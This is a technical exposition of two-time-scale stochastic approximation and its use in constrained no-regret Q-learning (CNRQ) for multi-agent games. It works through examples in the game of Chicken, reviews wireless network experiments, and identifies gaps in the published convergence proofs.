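If this equation has a globally stable point $x^*$, the pair $(x_n,y_n)$ converges to $(x^*,\Lambda(x^*))$ with probability one, provided the estimates stay bounded.

Convergence can depend on which part is fast. In the unstable example from the discussion of uneven rates, the first estimate, $x$, has velocity $0.5x-y$, and the second, $y$, has velocity $x-y$. If the second is fast, it settles at $y=x$, and the first then follows $dx/dt=-0.5x$ to zero. If the first is fast, it moves away from $2y$ for any fixed $y$ and never settles.

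The proof starts on the fast clock, where the slow update has step size $\gamma$ and an extra factor $\alpha/\gamma$ that makes it a vanishing disturbance. The pair $(x,y)$ therefore follows $dx/dt=0$, $dy/dt=G(x,y)$. Since $x$ is constant along every solution, every limit point satisfies $y=\Lambda(x)$ by the earlier invariance argument for global attractors. Because $\Lambda$ is continuous, the distance between $y_n$ and $\Lambda(x_n)$ tends to zero. On the slow clock, this distance is another vanishing error, so the single-time-scale theory applies to $x$.

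### The version with local clocks and set-valued fields

Perkins and Leslie extend this argument to local clocks and set-valued mean fields. Their assumptions B1 to B5 adapt A1 to A5, and B6 is new.

- B1. Both groups of estimates stay in compact sets, and their biases vanish.
- B2. Both step-size sequences satisfy A2, and $\alpha(n)/\gamma(n)\to0$.
- B3. $G$ satisfies the three conditions for set-valued mean fields, and so does $F$ as a function of $x$ for each fixed $y$. The graph of $F$ is closed in $x$ and $y$ together.
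- B4. A single Markov chain determines which slow and fast entries the learner updates at each stage.
- B5. The noise in each group satisfies one of the two conditions in A5, not necessarily the same one.
- B6. For every $x$ and every floor $\tau>0$, the inclusion $dy/dt\in\Omega_\tau\cdot G(x,y)$ has a single point $\Lambda(x)$ as its global attractor, and $\Lambda$ is bounded and continuous.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 4.7 states that the slow path is, with probability one, an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory of

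$$\frac{dx}{dt}\in\Omega_\tau\cdot F\big(x,\Lambda(x)\big).$$

By Corollary 4.8, the slow estimates converge to $A$ if the same set $A$ is a global attractor of this inclusion for every $\tau>0$. As in the theorem for one time scale, it must be possible to choose the velocities of entries with separate rates independently.

B6 is weaker than Borkar's condition because it only requires $\Lambda$ to be continuous. If $\Lambda$ jumped at some $x$, a tiny change in the slow iterate could send the fast estimates to a distant point, and they would be far from converged while they moved there. The graph of the slow mean field could also fail to be closed.

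B1 still assumes boundedness. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the Borkar–Meyn criterion for learners whose data come from a Markov chain. Its main new step is to bound the fast estimates by the running maximum of the slow ones.

### A single agent with fast values and a slow policy

Perkins and Leslie apply the theorem to one agent in a Markov decision process. The agent stores a Q-table and a policy $\pi$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, it revises $Q(s,a)$ by the usual Q-learning update, with step size $\gamma(\phi(s,a))$, and moves its policy towards a best response:

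$$\pi_s\leftarrow\pi_s+\alpha\big(\nu(s)\big)\big[b_s(Q)-\pi_s\big].$$

The local clock $\phi$ counts visits to the state-action pair, $\nu$ counts visits to the state, and $b_s(Q)$ is a best response to the Q-values in state $s$. (Perkins and Leslie do not scale rewards by $1-\rho$, but this does not affect the argument.) The agent plays $\pi$ with some exploration mixed in, but the Q-update averages future values over $\pi$ itself. Exploration therefore affects how often each entry is updated, but not the value it approaches.

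For a fixed policy $\pi$, the correct values $Q^\pi$ are the only attractor for every floor, by the contraction argument. These values also vary continuously with $\pi$, so B6 holds. Perkins and Leslie do not check B1 for this algorithm. They assume only that rewards have finite variance, and B1 does not hold for every such reward distribution. It does hold if rewards are bounded and step sizes are at most 1.

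The policy then follows

$$\frac{d\pi_s}{dt}\in[\tau,1]\cdot\big(b_s(Q^\pi)-\pi_s\big)\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

The Lyapunov function is the policy's shortfall from the optimal values, summed over states:

$$W(\pi)=\sum_s\big[V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)\big].$$

To see why it falls, let $g(s)=\max_aQ^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ be the gain from switching to the best action once in state $s$. Moving $\pi_s$ towards a best response at rate $\omega_s$ raises the value of $s$ at rate $\omega_sg(s)$. Improvements in other states can only add to this, so $dV^\pi(s)/dt\ge\tau g(s)$ and

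$$\frac{dW}{dt}\le-\tau\sum_sg(s).$$

The published lemma shows only that $W$ never rises, while the next step of the proof needs it to fall strictly outside the set of optimal policies. The gap is easy to close. Let $D$ be the largest shortfall, and let $s$ be a state where it occurs. An optimal action in $s$, followed by $\pi$, is worth at least $V^*(s)-\rho D$, because the later shortfall is at most $D$ and is discounted. The policy itself earns $V^*(s)-D$, so $g(s)\ge(1-\rho)D$. With $m$ states, $D$ is at least $W/m$, and therefore

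$$\frac{dW}{dt}\le-\frac{\tau(1-\rho)}{m}\,W.$$

By Corollary 4.8, the policy converges to the set of optimal policies, and the Q-values converge to their optimal values. If several actions are tied for best, the policy may keep moving among them.

This Lyapunov function does not work for several agents, because an agent that improves its own payoff can reduce the payoffs of others. Suppose two drivers in Chicken always give way at first and then move towards best responses at equal speed. Both dare more often until they reach the mixed Nash equilibrium, and each driver's payoff falls from 6 to 14/3.

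### Should values or play be fast?

Updating the values faster than the policy imitates policy iteration, a classical method that evaluates a policy fully before improving it. In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) update the policy faster instead, for a single agent. The policy adapts to the current values, so the slower values follow the Bellman equation for optimal play, as in value iteration. They prove that the values come within any chosen distance of the optimum if the policy is allowed to become nearly deterministic. In their experiments, the two methods have similar accuracy and computing time.

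With several agents, which half of the proof is easy depends on whether the values or the policies update faster. If the values update faster, the proof that they converge works in every stochastic game, because all tables approach their correct values when the joint policy is fixed. The hard part is showing that the policies settle when all agents change them at once. Some results don't require the policies to settle. For instance, *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) shows that the values can track a joint policy that never converges.

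If play changes much faster than the Q-values, the Q-values are nearly fixed and each state is an ordinary repeated game, so the results on regret matching apply. The slow values are harder to analyze, because play is only known to approach some correlated equilibrium. With a single agent this doesn't matter, since all best actions have the same value. In Chicken, however, a correlated equilibrium can be worth anything from 2 to 7 to a given driver. A slight change in the Q-values could move play from an equilibrium worth 7 to one worth 2, which can't happen under a contraction. B6 also fails, because the fast part has no single point to converge to. CNRQ must deal with this problem, and it uses three speeds instead of two.

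### How long the "slow" part stays fast

The condition $\alpha(n)/\gamma(n)\to0$ constrains only the limit. With fast steps of $n^{-0.6}$ and slow steps of $n^{-0.8}$ on a common clock, the ratio is $n^{-0.2}$, which reaches 1/10 at stage 100,000 and 1/100 at stage 10 billion. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest pairs such as $(\ln n)/n$ and $1/n$, which satisfy Borkar's balance condition, but their ratio shrinks even more slowly, to about 1/14 after a million stages and 1/28 after a trillion.

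Perkins and Leslie's Lemma 4.1 shows that the timescales remain separated when step sizes depend on local clocks. If every local clock is eventually at least $p_{\min}n$, a slow step is at most $A\,\alpha(n)$, where $A$ is the constant from A2, and a fast step is at least $\gamma(n)$. The ratio of slow to fast steps is therefore at most $A\,\alpha(n)/\gamma(n)$, which still tends to zero, although $A$ can be large.

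Suppose play is fast and Q-values are slow. The agents visit a certain state in half of all stages, and they visit one of its state-action pairs in 1% of all stages. At stage $n$, the step for play in that state is $(n/2)^{-0.6}$, and the step for the pair's Q-value is $(n/100)^{-0.8}$. The supposedly slow step remains the larger one until

$$n=\frac{100^4}{2^3}=12{,}500{,}000.$$

In Perkins and Leslie's order, the fast Q-value has the step $(n/100)^{-0.6}$ and the slow policy has the step $(n/2)^{-0.8}$, which is smaller from the beginning. The average speed per stage also depends on how often each update happens, so it is the step multiplied by the visit frequency. By this measure, the two speeds take longer to separate in the second order.

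| | Play fast, Q-values slow | Q-values fast, play slow |
|---|---|---|
| Slow step becomes smaller than the fast step | after 12.5 million stages | from the start |
| Slow part has the lower average speed | from the start | after 5,000 stages |
| Slow part has a tenth of the fast part's average speed | after 4,000 stages | after 500 million stages |

When play is learned faster than Q-values, the rarely updated Q-value changes in large jumps, but the policy has about 50 updates to adjust to each jump. When Q-values are learned faster, the policy changes in small steps, but about 50 of those steps occur for every update of that Q-value, so they may be based on an outdated estimate.

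A wider gap between the exponents makes the crossing happen earlier. With slow steps of $1/n$, it happens at about 35,000 stages instead of 12.5 million. However, slow time then advances only like $\ln n$, so the slow part takes longer to converge.

### When the fast part settles only on a set

Perkins and Leslie offer a replacement for B6, called B6′, under which the fast attractor $\Lambda(x)$ may be a set. The set must be non-empty, compact and convex, and its graph must be closed. The slow mean field must also be compatible with averaging. For any two points $\lambda,\lambda'$ in $\Lambda(x)$ and any weight $c$ between 0 and 1,

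$$c\,F(x,\lambda)+(1-c)\,F(x,\lambda')\subset F\big(x,\,c\lambda+(1-c)\lambda'\big).$$

This condition is needed because the fast estimates may keep moving inside $\Lambda(x)$. While $x$ moves slightly, they can visit many points of the set, and $x$ responds to the average of the corresponding velocities. The condition guarantees that this average is an allowed velocity.

If $F$ is single-valued, the two sides are equal, so $F$ must be affine in the fast estimates. Expected payoffs are linear in the joint distribution of play, and the correlated equilibria of a game with fixed payoffs form a convex set. Correlated equilibria therefore fit B6′ well if the fast estimates describe joint play.

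Averaging players' separate mixed strategies across equilibria may not produce another equilibrium. In Chicken, a driver's payoffs in the two pure Nash equilibria are 7 and 2, which average 4.5. If each driver's strategy is averaged across those equilibria, each dares half the time. This gives an expected payoff of 3.75 and is not an equilibrium.

B6′ gives up information about the slow motion. Suppose a driver slowly estimates its average payoff $v$ while fast play approaches the correlated equilibria of Chicken. If play settled at the referee's draw, $v$ would follow $dv/dt=5-v$ and converge to 5. If all we know is the set of equilibria, the inclusion is

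$$\frac{dv}{dt}\in[\,2-v,\;7-v\,],$$

whose attractor is the whole interval $[2,7]$. The inclusion contains no information about which equilibrium play approaches, how long it stays there or whether it later moves to another. A Lyapunov function for the slow part must therefore decrease for every possible choice from $\Lambda(x)$, including choices that the algorithm would never make.

In *Stochastic recursive inclusion in two timescales*, Selvan and Bhatnagar (2015) argue that most applications violate both B6 and B6′ because the sets involved aren't convex. They collect the slow velocities for all points of $\Lambda(x)$ and take the closed convex hull. The resulting inclusion satisfies the usual conditions if $\Lambda(x)$ is stable, has a closed graph and grows at most linearly. This removes the convexity assumptions, but the hull can add velocities and so enlarge the attractor. Their theorem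 also assumes that every entry is updated at every stage.

In *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions in two timescales with non-additive iterate dependent Markov noise*, Yaji and Bhatnagar (2016) extend the approach to data from Markov chains that depend on the estimates. They describe the slow velocity as an average over probability distributions on $\Lambda(x)$.

### When neither part converges

If the fast estimates never settle, for example because they cycle, the slow part responds to the share of time they spend at each point. Borkar's 2024 paper shows that some distributions of time across these points are impossible.

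Any smooth function $f(y)$ of the fast estimates can change only by a limited amount, because the estimates are bounded. But a fixed stretch of slow time contains more and more fast time, so the average rate of change of $f$ per unit of fast time goes to zero. This holds for every smooth $f$, so the distribution of time spent at each point approaches an invariant distribution of the fast equation with $x$ fixed. If a solution's starting point is drawn from an invariant distribution, the solution has the same distribution at every later time.

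The slow estimates follow an inclusion whose velocities are the averages of $F(x,y)$ over these invariant distributions. The invariant distributions form a non-empty, compact and convex set with a closed graph, so no assumption like B6′ is needed. The limit set of the slow path is internally chain transitive for this inclusion, whether or not the path converges. However, Borkar assumes bounded estimates, Lipschitz mean fields, which exclude best responses, and updates of every entry at every stage, which exclude local clocks.

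For example, suppose the fast estimates $(y_1,y_2)$ spiral onto the unit circle and then move around it at constant speed, and let the slow variable $x$ have velocity $y_1-x$. The global attractor of the fast equation is the whole disc, because the origin is an unstable rest point. The convex-hull method allows every value of $y_1$ between $-1$ and $1$, so it shows only that $x$ converges to the interval $[-1,1]$. The invariant distributions are the uniform distribution on the circle, the point mass at the origin, and mixtures of the two. The average of $y_1$ is zero under all of them, so the averaged slow equation is $dx/dt=-x$ and $x$ converges to 0.

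If the slow velocity is instead $y_1^2-x$, the average of $y_1^2$ is 1/2 on the circle and 0 at the origin, so the inclusion only confines $x$ to $[0,\tfrac12]$. Noise in every direction would push the fast estimates away from the origin, and $x$ would then approach 1/2. Borkar considers whether noise can rule out such unstable distributions in general, but finding a general rule remains an open problem.

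## How does no-regret Q-learning combine these tools?

If the transition probabilities and everyone's rewards were known, one could search for a stationary correlated equilibrium by repeating three calculations: averaging the Q-values under the current policy to get each state's value, recomputing the Q-values from the Bellman equations, and picking a new correlated equilibrium of the auxiliary game in each state. Q-learning replaces the Bellman step with sampled updates. Algorithms of this kind differ mainly in how they find the equilibrium. CE-Q solves for it, QnR finds it by simulated play, and constrained no-regret Q-learning (CNRQ) has the agents approach it while they play the actual game.

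### CE-Q solves for an equilibrium at every stage

Greenwald and Hall (2003) introduced CE-Q in *Correlated Q-Learning*. After each transition, the learner takes the current Q-values at the new state as the payoffs of an ordinary game, computes a correlated equilibrium of that game, and uses the equilibrium's value in the Q-learning update. With four agents and three actions each, this means finding 81 probabilities that satisfy 24 obedience inequalities at every stage.

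These inequalities involve every agent's payoffs, so each agent has to observe everyone's rewards and keep a copy of everyone's Q-table. The agents must also choose the same equilibrium when there are several. One way to ensure this is a utilitarian rule that picks the equilibrium with the largest sum of Q-values. In Chicken, this rule puts probability 1/2 on both drivers giving way and 1/4 on each one-sided outcome, so each driver's expected payoff is 5.25.

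Even if the drivers agree on the distribution, they still need a shared random draw, because each should dare a quarter of the time but never when the other does. If they draw separately, they crash one time in sixteen. Separate draws are also not an equilibrium, since each driver then earns 5.25 on average by always daring and only 5 by always giving way. Hakami and Dehghan therefore distinguish centralised CE-Q, in which a central coordinator directs the agents' play, from a semi-distributed version in which each agent solves for the equilibrium on its own.

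Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, proved that certain variants of CE-Q converge to stationary correlated equilibria in zero-sum games and in games where all agents have the same interests. For other games, they tested CE-Q on a standard set of problems. Greenwald and Zinkevich (2005), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Correlated Equilibrium Policies*, gave a fixed-point proof that such equilibria exist, which motivated their search for such a fixed point. Even when a fixed point exists, the iteration can fail to reach it, for instance because the chosen equilibrium jumps when the Q-values change slightly.

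### QnR replaces the solver with simulated play

In *Correlated and No-Regret Learning in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Hall and Gondek set out to merge research on whether simple learners reach equilibria in repeated games with research on whether local updates find the right Q-values. Their algorithm, QnR, has an outer loop in which each agent updates its Q-table. In the inner loop, the agents hold the Q-values fixed and use a no-regret rule to play each state's auxiliary game against one another. Once the positive regrets have fallen to zero, the frequencies of this simulated play form a correlated equilibrium, which the outer loop uses to compute the next values.

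QnR needs no equilibrium solver, and no agent needs to know another's rewards. But the inner loop can be slow. In Chicken, the finite-time bound for regret matching guarantees a root-mean-square regret of 0.02 only after 10,000 rounds, so a thousand outer steps at that accuracy could take ten million rounds of simulated play. The agents have to pause the real game for these rounds, share a second stage count, and agree on when to stop. Hakami and Dehghan say that cost constraints would require a third loop. They know of no convergence proof for QnR and say the nested loops make one difficult.

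### One stage of CNRQ

CNRQ (Hakami and Dehghan; preprint 2014, journal version 2016) removes the inner loop. The agents play only the real game, and they adjust each estimate slightly at each relevant stage.

Each agent $k$ may have a constraint. Besides the reward $u_k(s,a)$ it incurs a cost $c_k(s,a)$, such as the energy it uses, and its long-run cost should not exceed a budget $D_k$. The agent puts a price $\lambda_k\ge0$ on the cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and learns from the adjusted reward

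$$\ell_k=u_k(s,a)-\lambda_k\,\big[c_k(s,a)-D_k\big].$$

Suppose the agents play $a$ in state $s$ and the game moves to $s'$. Agent $k$ then does the following.

1. It updates its record of joint play in $s$, where $e_a$ is the distribution that puts all its weight on $a$: $\;\pi_s\leftarrow\pi_s+\gamma(\phi(s))\,[e_a-\pi_s]$.
2. It computes $\ell_k$ and updates one Q-value, averaging the next state's entries over the record of play there:
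$$Q_k(s,a)\leftarrow Q_k(s,a)+\alpha(\nu(s,a))\Big[(1-\rho)\,\ell_k+\rho\sum_b\pi_{s'}(b)\,Q_k(s',b)-Q_k(s,a)\Big].$$
3. It raises the multiplier if the cost exceeded the budget and lowers it otherwise, $\;\lambda_k\leftarrow\lambda_k+\beta(n)\,[c_k(s,a)-D_k]$, but keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum.
4. It updates its regret matrix for $s$ with step size $\gamma(\phi(s))$. Each entry moves towards this stage's contribution, which is $Q_k(s,(j,a_{-k}))-Q_k(s,(i,a_{-k}))$ if the agent played $i$ and zero otherwise.
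5. It divides the positive regrets by a constant $\mu$ to get the switching probabilities of a Markov chain on its actions, and finds an invariant distribution $\hat p$ of the chain for the new state. This is the regret-matching variant whose cancellation makes the opponents' behaviour irrelevant.
6. It draws its next action from $(1-\epsilon)\hat p+\epsilon/m$, where $m$ is its number of actions, so it explores with probability $\epsilon$.

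Here $\phi(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, $\nu(s,a)$ is the number of those visits in which the joint action was $a$, and $n$ is the total number of stages. The algorithm also smooths the positive-part function at zero before applying it to the regrets, so that the switching probabilities vary smoothly.

For example, two drivers play Chicken, and a crash sends both to a garage for one stage. The parameters are $\rho=1/2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, with step sizes of 0.1 for play and regrets, 0.02 for Q-values and 0.001 for multipliers. Daring uses 1 unit of a driver's fuel, giving way uses none, the budget is 0.2 and the multiplier is 0.5. One driver's Q-values on the road are 5 if both give way, 3 if only the other dares, 6 if only this driver dares, and 1 for a crash. This driver now dares, the other gives way, and the game stays on the road.

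| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of "I dare, the other gives way" | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Frequency of each other outcome | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Q-value of "I dare, the other gives way" | 6 | 5.986 |
| Multiplier | 0.5 | 0.5008 |
| Regret for daring | 0.25 | 0.126 |
| Regret for giving way | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The adjusted reward is $7-0.5\cdot0.8=6.6$, and the road's value under the new record of play is 3.975. The Q-value therefore moves towards $(6.6+3.975)/2\approx5.29$. Because daring worked well this time, the regret for it halves but stays positive. The driver's invariant distribution puts all its weight on giving way, and with exploration the driver dares next time with probability 0.05.

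The stored regret differs slightly from 0.130, the value computed from the new record and table. The matrix averages contributions computed from older Q-values, while the definition of a correlated equilibrium uses current ones. Hakami and Dehghan treat the two as equal. The gap vanishes in the limit if the Q-values change ever more slowly relative to the regrets.

In describing exploration, they wrongly equate the mixture in step 6 with the invariant distribution of a "trembled" chain, which follows the regrets with weight $1-\epsilon$ and jumps to a random action with weight $\epsilon$. With $\mu=15$, the regret in the example produces a switching probability below 1%, so the random jumps dominate the trembled chain, and a driver who followed it would dare about 46% of the time. As the regrets shrink, such play would become almost uniformly random. Only the mixture in step 6 keeps most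 of the weight on regret matching, so the proof below should be read as using that mixture.

The Q-update also differs between versions of the preprint. The version described above updates only the entry for the joint action that the agents played. Another version updates the entries for all of the agent's own actions against the opponents' observed play, using the observed next state for each. This is wrong if the transition depends on the agent's own action. For example, when only the other driver dares, this version would update the value of a crash as if both drivers were still on the road afterward.

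### Play is fastest and prices are slowest

All three sequences of step sizes must have infinite sums and finite sums of squares, and the ratios $\alpha(n)/\gamma(n)$ and $\beta(n)/\alpha(n)$ must tend to zero. Play and regrets therefore move fastest, Q-values more slowly and multipliers slowest. Here is one choice that qualifies, with the sum of the first million steps as a measure of elapsed time:

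| Estimates | Clock | Step size | Time after a million updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of play, regrets | visits to the state | $n^{-0.6}$ | 626 |
| Q-values | visits to the state with that joint action | $n^{-0.8}$ | 75 |
| Multipliers | all stages | $1/n$ | 14 |

With these step sizes, $\pi_s$ is a recency-weighted average of past play rather than its plain frequency. After a million visits to a state, about 63% of the weight lies on the last 4,000 visits. This weighting reduces the influence of play from when the Q-values were still poor, but the convergence theorem then applies to the weighted average.

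Hakami and Dehghan call the updates of play and regrets simple cumulative averages, which would require steps of $1/n$. The conditions allow this, but the steps for the Q-values and the multipliers must then shrink even faster, for example like $1/(n\ln n)$ and $1/(n\ln n\,\ln\ln n)$. Between the millionth and the trillionth update, the Q-values would advance by only 0.69 units of time and the multipliers by 0.23. With $\rho=0.9$, 0.69 units reduce the contraction bound on the error in the Q-values by about 7%.

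### What each agent has to observe

A CNRQ agent must observe the state, the other agents' actions, and its own reward and cost. It doesn't need the others' rewards, costs or multipliers, so it is an uncoupled learner. It can learn its own rewards by trying joint actions, without knowing a formula for them. All agents see the same joint actions and use the same step sizes for play, so they keep identical records of joint play without exchanging them.

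The algorithm as written requires each device to know the others' actions, because its first step records them and every lookup in the joint-action table uses them. Hakami and Dehghan write that in their uplink example the devices can learn from feedback on their own data rate and power use alone, but a device would first have to infer from its data rate which of the others had transmitted.

### The published proof

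The proof holds the multipliers fixed and applies the two-time-scale theorem of Perkins and Leslie to the pair formed by play and Q-values. Play is the fast part. For agent $k$, the target of $\pi_s$ combines a distribution from the agent's own balance equations with an arbitrary distribution for everyone else, which makes the mean field set-valued. The Q-values are the slow part, with the mean field

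$$F(Q,\pi)=H(Q,\pi)-Q,\qquad H_{(s,a)}(Q,\pi)=(1-\rho)\,\ell_k(s,a)+\rho\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_b\pi_{s'}(b)\,Q(s',b).$$

The authors check the technical assumptions with four lemmas, proved in a supplement. They regard the step-size assumption, B2, as already covered by their own conditions.

- Lemma I covers B1, boundedness. The record of play consists of probabilities, and the Q-values stay bounded because rewards, costs and multipliers are bounded.
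- Lemma II covers B3. Both mean fields have closed graphs, convex values and at most linear growth in the sense the theorem requires.
- Lemma III covers B4. The sets of entries updated at successive stages form a suitable Markov chain, and, because the agents keep exploring, play visits each state and each joint action in it in a minimum proportion of stages.
- Lemma IV covers B5, the condition on the noise.

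Lemma V concerns the limit of the fast part when the Q-values are fixed. Let $\Pi^{ce}(Q)$ be the set of policies that form a correlated equilibrium of the auxiliary game in every state. Hakami and Dehghan use results from Greenwald and Zinkevich that this set is non-empty, compact and convex, and that the map $Q \mapsto \Pi^{ce}(Q)$ has a closed graph. They analyze the regrets instead of play, using the Lyapunov function for several repeated games with one rate per state. For every floor $\tau>0$, this function decreases while any regret is positive, so play approaches $\Pi^{ce}(Q)$.

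The fast part thus converges to a set rather than a point. Lemma V also shows that the set of velocities $F(Q,\pi)$, with $\pi$ ranging over $\Pi^{ce}(Q)$, is convex. This holds because $H$ is affine in $\pi$ when $Q$ is fixed, which is what the set-valued condition B6′ asks of a single-valued field. By Perkins and Leslie's theorem, the Q-values then follow

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}\in\Omega_\tau\cdot F\big(Q,\Pi^{ce}(Q)\big).$$

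According to Lemma VI, this inclusion has a unique global attractor. For any fixed policy, $H$ is a contraction with factor $\rho$, and remains one when the entries move at different positive rates. (The published factor, $1-\zeta(1-\rho)$, uses the largest rate for $\zeta$ where it should use the smallest, but the result is below 1 either way.) The paper concludes that the Q-values converge to the correct values for any policy, including correlated equilibrium policies, although the policy in the inclusion can change with $Q$.

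Theorem II combines the lemmas. For fixed multipliers, the Q-values converge to a limit $Q^\lambda$, and play converges to $\Pi^{ce}(Q^\lambda)$, the set of stationary correlated equilibria for those values. The text after the theorem describes the result as convergence to a small neighbourhood of the equilibria. This description is more accurate when agents never stop exploring, because exploration leaves some regret.

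### The multiplier step

The last part of the proof lets the multipliers move. It treats $\lambda_k$ as in a constrained problem with one agent, where the right price minimises the best adjusted value the agent can achieve:

$$\min_{\lambda_k\ge0}\;\max_{\text{policy}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\rho)\sum_n\rho^n\,\ell_k(\lambda_k,s^n,a^n)\Big].$$

Suppose the other driver in single-state Chicken always gives way, and the fuel budget is still 0.2. The best adjusted value is then $0.2\lambda+\max(7-\lambda,\,6)$, which is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 6.2. At $\lambda=1$ the driver is indifferent between daring and giving way, and it can use exactly its budget by daring 20% of the time, which earns $0.2\cdot7+0.8\cdot6=6.2$. If it dares more often, $\lambda$ rises and daring becomes worse than giving way, while daring less often makes $\lambda$ fall.

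Theorem I of Hakami and Dehghan carries this over to the game. When the other agents all obey a referee, agent $k$ faces a Markov decision process, and the referee's policy is a correlated equilibrium exactly when obeying is optimal for every agent in its own process. The adjusted value at a correlated equilibrium is therefore the maximum in the formula above, given the others' behaviour. The proof treats this value, $\mathcal G_k(\lambda_k)$, as a convex, piecewise linear function of the price. Its slope is the budget minus the expected cost, so the multiplier update moves downhill on average, follows the inclusion $-d\lambda_k/dt\in\partial\mathcal G_k(\lambda_k)$, and converges to the minimisers. Here $\partial\mathcal G_k$ is the set of slopes, which has more than one element at a kink.

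Convexity holds in the one-agent problem because the opponents' behaviour stays fixed as the price $\lambda$ changes, but in a game the opponents react. Suppose the other driver has no fuel constraint, and play starts with the constrained driver daring and the other giving way. This remains an equilibrium while $\lambda<1$, with an adjusted value of $7-0.8\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, daring is never worthwhile for the constrained driver. In the only remaining correlated equilibrium, the other driver dares, and the adjusted value is $2+0.2\lambda$. The value therefore drops from 6.2 to 2.2 at $\lambda=1$, and a convex function cannot jump in the interior of its domain.

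The price then falls again because the driver is no longer using fuel. But the agents can keep playing the same equilibrium, since giving way to a driver who dares is an equilibrium at every lower price too. The multiplier ends at zero, and the driver earns 2 without using any of its budget. This outcome is an equilibrium that satisfies the constraint, so CNRQ has not failed outright. But $\mathcal G_k(0)$ is 7 at one equilibrium and 2 at the other, so it does not depend on the price alone. Proving that the multipliers converge requires either an assumption about which equilibrium the agents play as prices change or a different proof.

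The algorithm also enforces a slightly different constraint from the formula's. The adjusted value discounts future costs, but the multiplier is updated using the undiscounted cost of every stage, so it controls the long-run average. Suppose the game alternates between a state with cost 1 and a state with cost 0, and $\rho=1/2$. The average cost is 1/2, but the discounted cost is 2/3 from the first state and 1/3 from the second. With a budget of 1/2, the average constraint holds even though the discounted constraint fails from the first state. For applications such as battery use, the designer may want to limit the average anyway.

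*On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) proves that approximate stationary equilibria and stationary weak correlated equilibria, a less demanding kind, exist in a class of constrained games with general state spaces. Computing them is at least as hard as in unconstrained games, because those are the special case where no budget binds. As *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) notes, the researchers who proved the hardness result for stationary coarse correlated equilibria instead designed a learner for policies that change over time.

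### The wireless experiments

Hakami and Dehghan tested CNRQ on a simulated mobile network in which four small cells, such as home base stations, share a frequency band with one large cell. They compared it with both versions of CE-Q, adding multipliers to each and selecting equilibria with the utilitarian rule. They measured the small cells' total data rate and checked whether the algorithms satisfied the constraints.

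In the uplink test, one device in each small cell either transmits at 1 mW or stays silent, and its average power may not exceed 0.75 mW. The state records whether a user of the large cell is occupying the channel. CNRQ achieved a higher total rate than semi-distributed CE-Q but a lower one than centralised CE-Q. Centralised CE-Q has an advantage because it looks for the equilibrium with the highest total value, while CNRQ takes whichever one its play approaches. All three met the power constraint in the long run.

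At the signal strengths used in the experiment, interference matters far more than noise. When the large cell is idle, a device that transmits alone gets over 21 Mbit/s, while four devices transmitting together get just under 5 Mbit/s in total. A device gains nothing by staying silent, so without a power limit every device would always transmit. The multipliers give devices their only reason to hold back, so the experiment is a reasonable test of them.

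It is a weak test of the link between values and play because the devices' actions do not affect whether the large cell's user transmits. The future term in a Q-value is therefore the same for every joint action in a state and cancels out of the regrets. A stationary correlated equilibrium is then just a correlated equilibrium of each state's one-stage game, so the circularity that makes stochastic games difficult doesn't arise.

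The downlink test does have this circularity. Each small base station chooses a power of 0, 10 or 100 mW, and the state is the number of packets waiting at the large cell's base station. Interference from the small cells slows that station and lengthens its queue, which should average at most 10 packets. Packets arrive at an average of 5.5 per millisecond, or about 11.3 Mbit/s.

| | CNRQ | Semi-distributed CE-Q | Centralised CE-Q |
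|---|---|---|---|
| Uplink: total rate | middle | lowest | highest |
| Uplink: power limit | kept | kept | kept |
| Downlink: queue limit | kept | broken by a relatively large margin | kept |

Semi-distributed CE-Q achieved a slightly higher total rate in the downlink test by letting the queue grow too long. It broke the queue limit at every traffic level tested, from 4.5 to 8.5 packets per millisecond, while the other two algorithms stayed within it. This constraint is harder to handle than the power limit because no small station controls the queue alone. All four have multipliers for the same limit, but if one stops transmitting, the queue may still grow because the others continue.

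Centralised CE-Q is treated as a benchmark that is known to converge. But the proof by Greenwald and colleagues covers certain variants in zero-sum and common-interest games, and the wireless games are neither. The good performance of centralised CE-Q in these tests is therefore an experimental finding.

Simulations of this size can expose a failure, as they did for semi-distributed CE-Q. They also show that CNRQ can satisfy its constraints in two games, but they give little evidence about large numbers of agents. An uplink device has only 32 Q-values to learn, for two states and 16 joint actions. The downlink test already has 81 joint actions for every queue length. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a joint action that all four stations would otherwise avoid occurs about once in 810,000 visits to a given queue length.

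The plots also do not show whether play reached a correlated equilibrium, because they include data rates, costs and how often individual agents choose certain actions, but no regrets. An agent's own action frequencies are not enough to tell. In the utilitarian equilibrium of Chicken, each driver dares a quarter of the time. The drivers would dare just as often if they drew their actions independently with the same probabilities, but that would not be an equilibrium. Plotting the largest positive entry in the agents' regret matrices would have tested for equilibrium directly, and every CNRQ agent already stores the numbers needed to compute it.

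## What extra assumptions does the convergence proof need?

The convergence proof for CNRQ depends on Lemma VI, the claim that the inclusion for the Q-values has a unique global attractor. The argument for the lemma is correct for any fixed policy, but the policy in the inclusion changes with the Q-values.

### Where the contraction breaks down

Take two Q-tables, $Q$ and $Q'$. If both agents' futures follow the same policy $\pi$, the two values of a state are averages with the same weights, so they differ by at most the largest difference between the tables. Discounting then shrinks the difference by the factor $\rho$. In the inclusion, however, each table comes with its own equilibrium, $\pi$ for $Q$ and $\pi'$ for $Q'$. The values of state $s$ then differ by

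$$\sum_a\pi_s(a)\,\big[Q(s,a)-Q'(s,a)\big]+\sum_a\big[\pi_s(a)-\pi'_s(a)\big]\,Q'(s,a).$$

Hakami and Dehghan bound only the first sum, which shrinks as the tables get closer. The second sum depends on how far apart the two equilibria are, and it can stay large even when the tables are almost identical.

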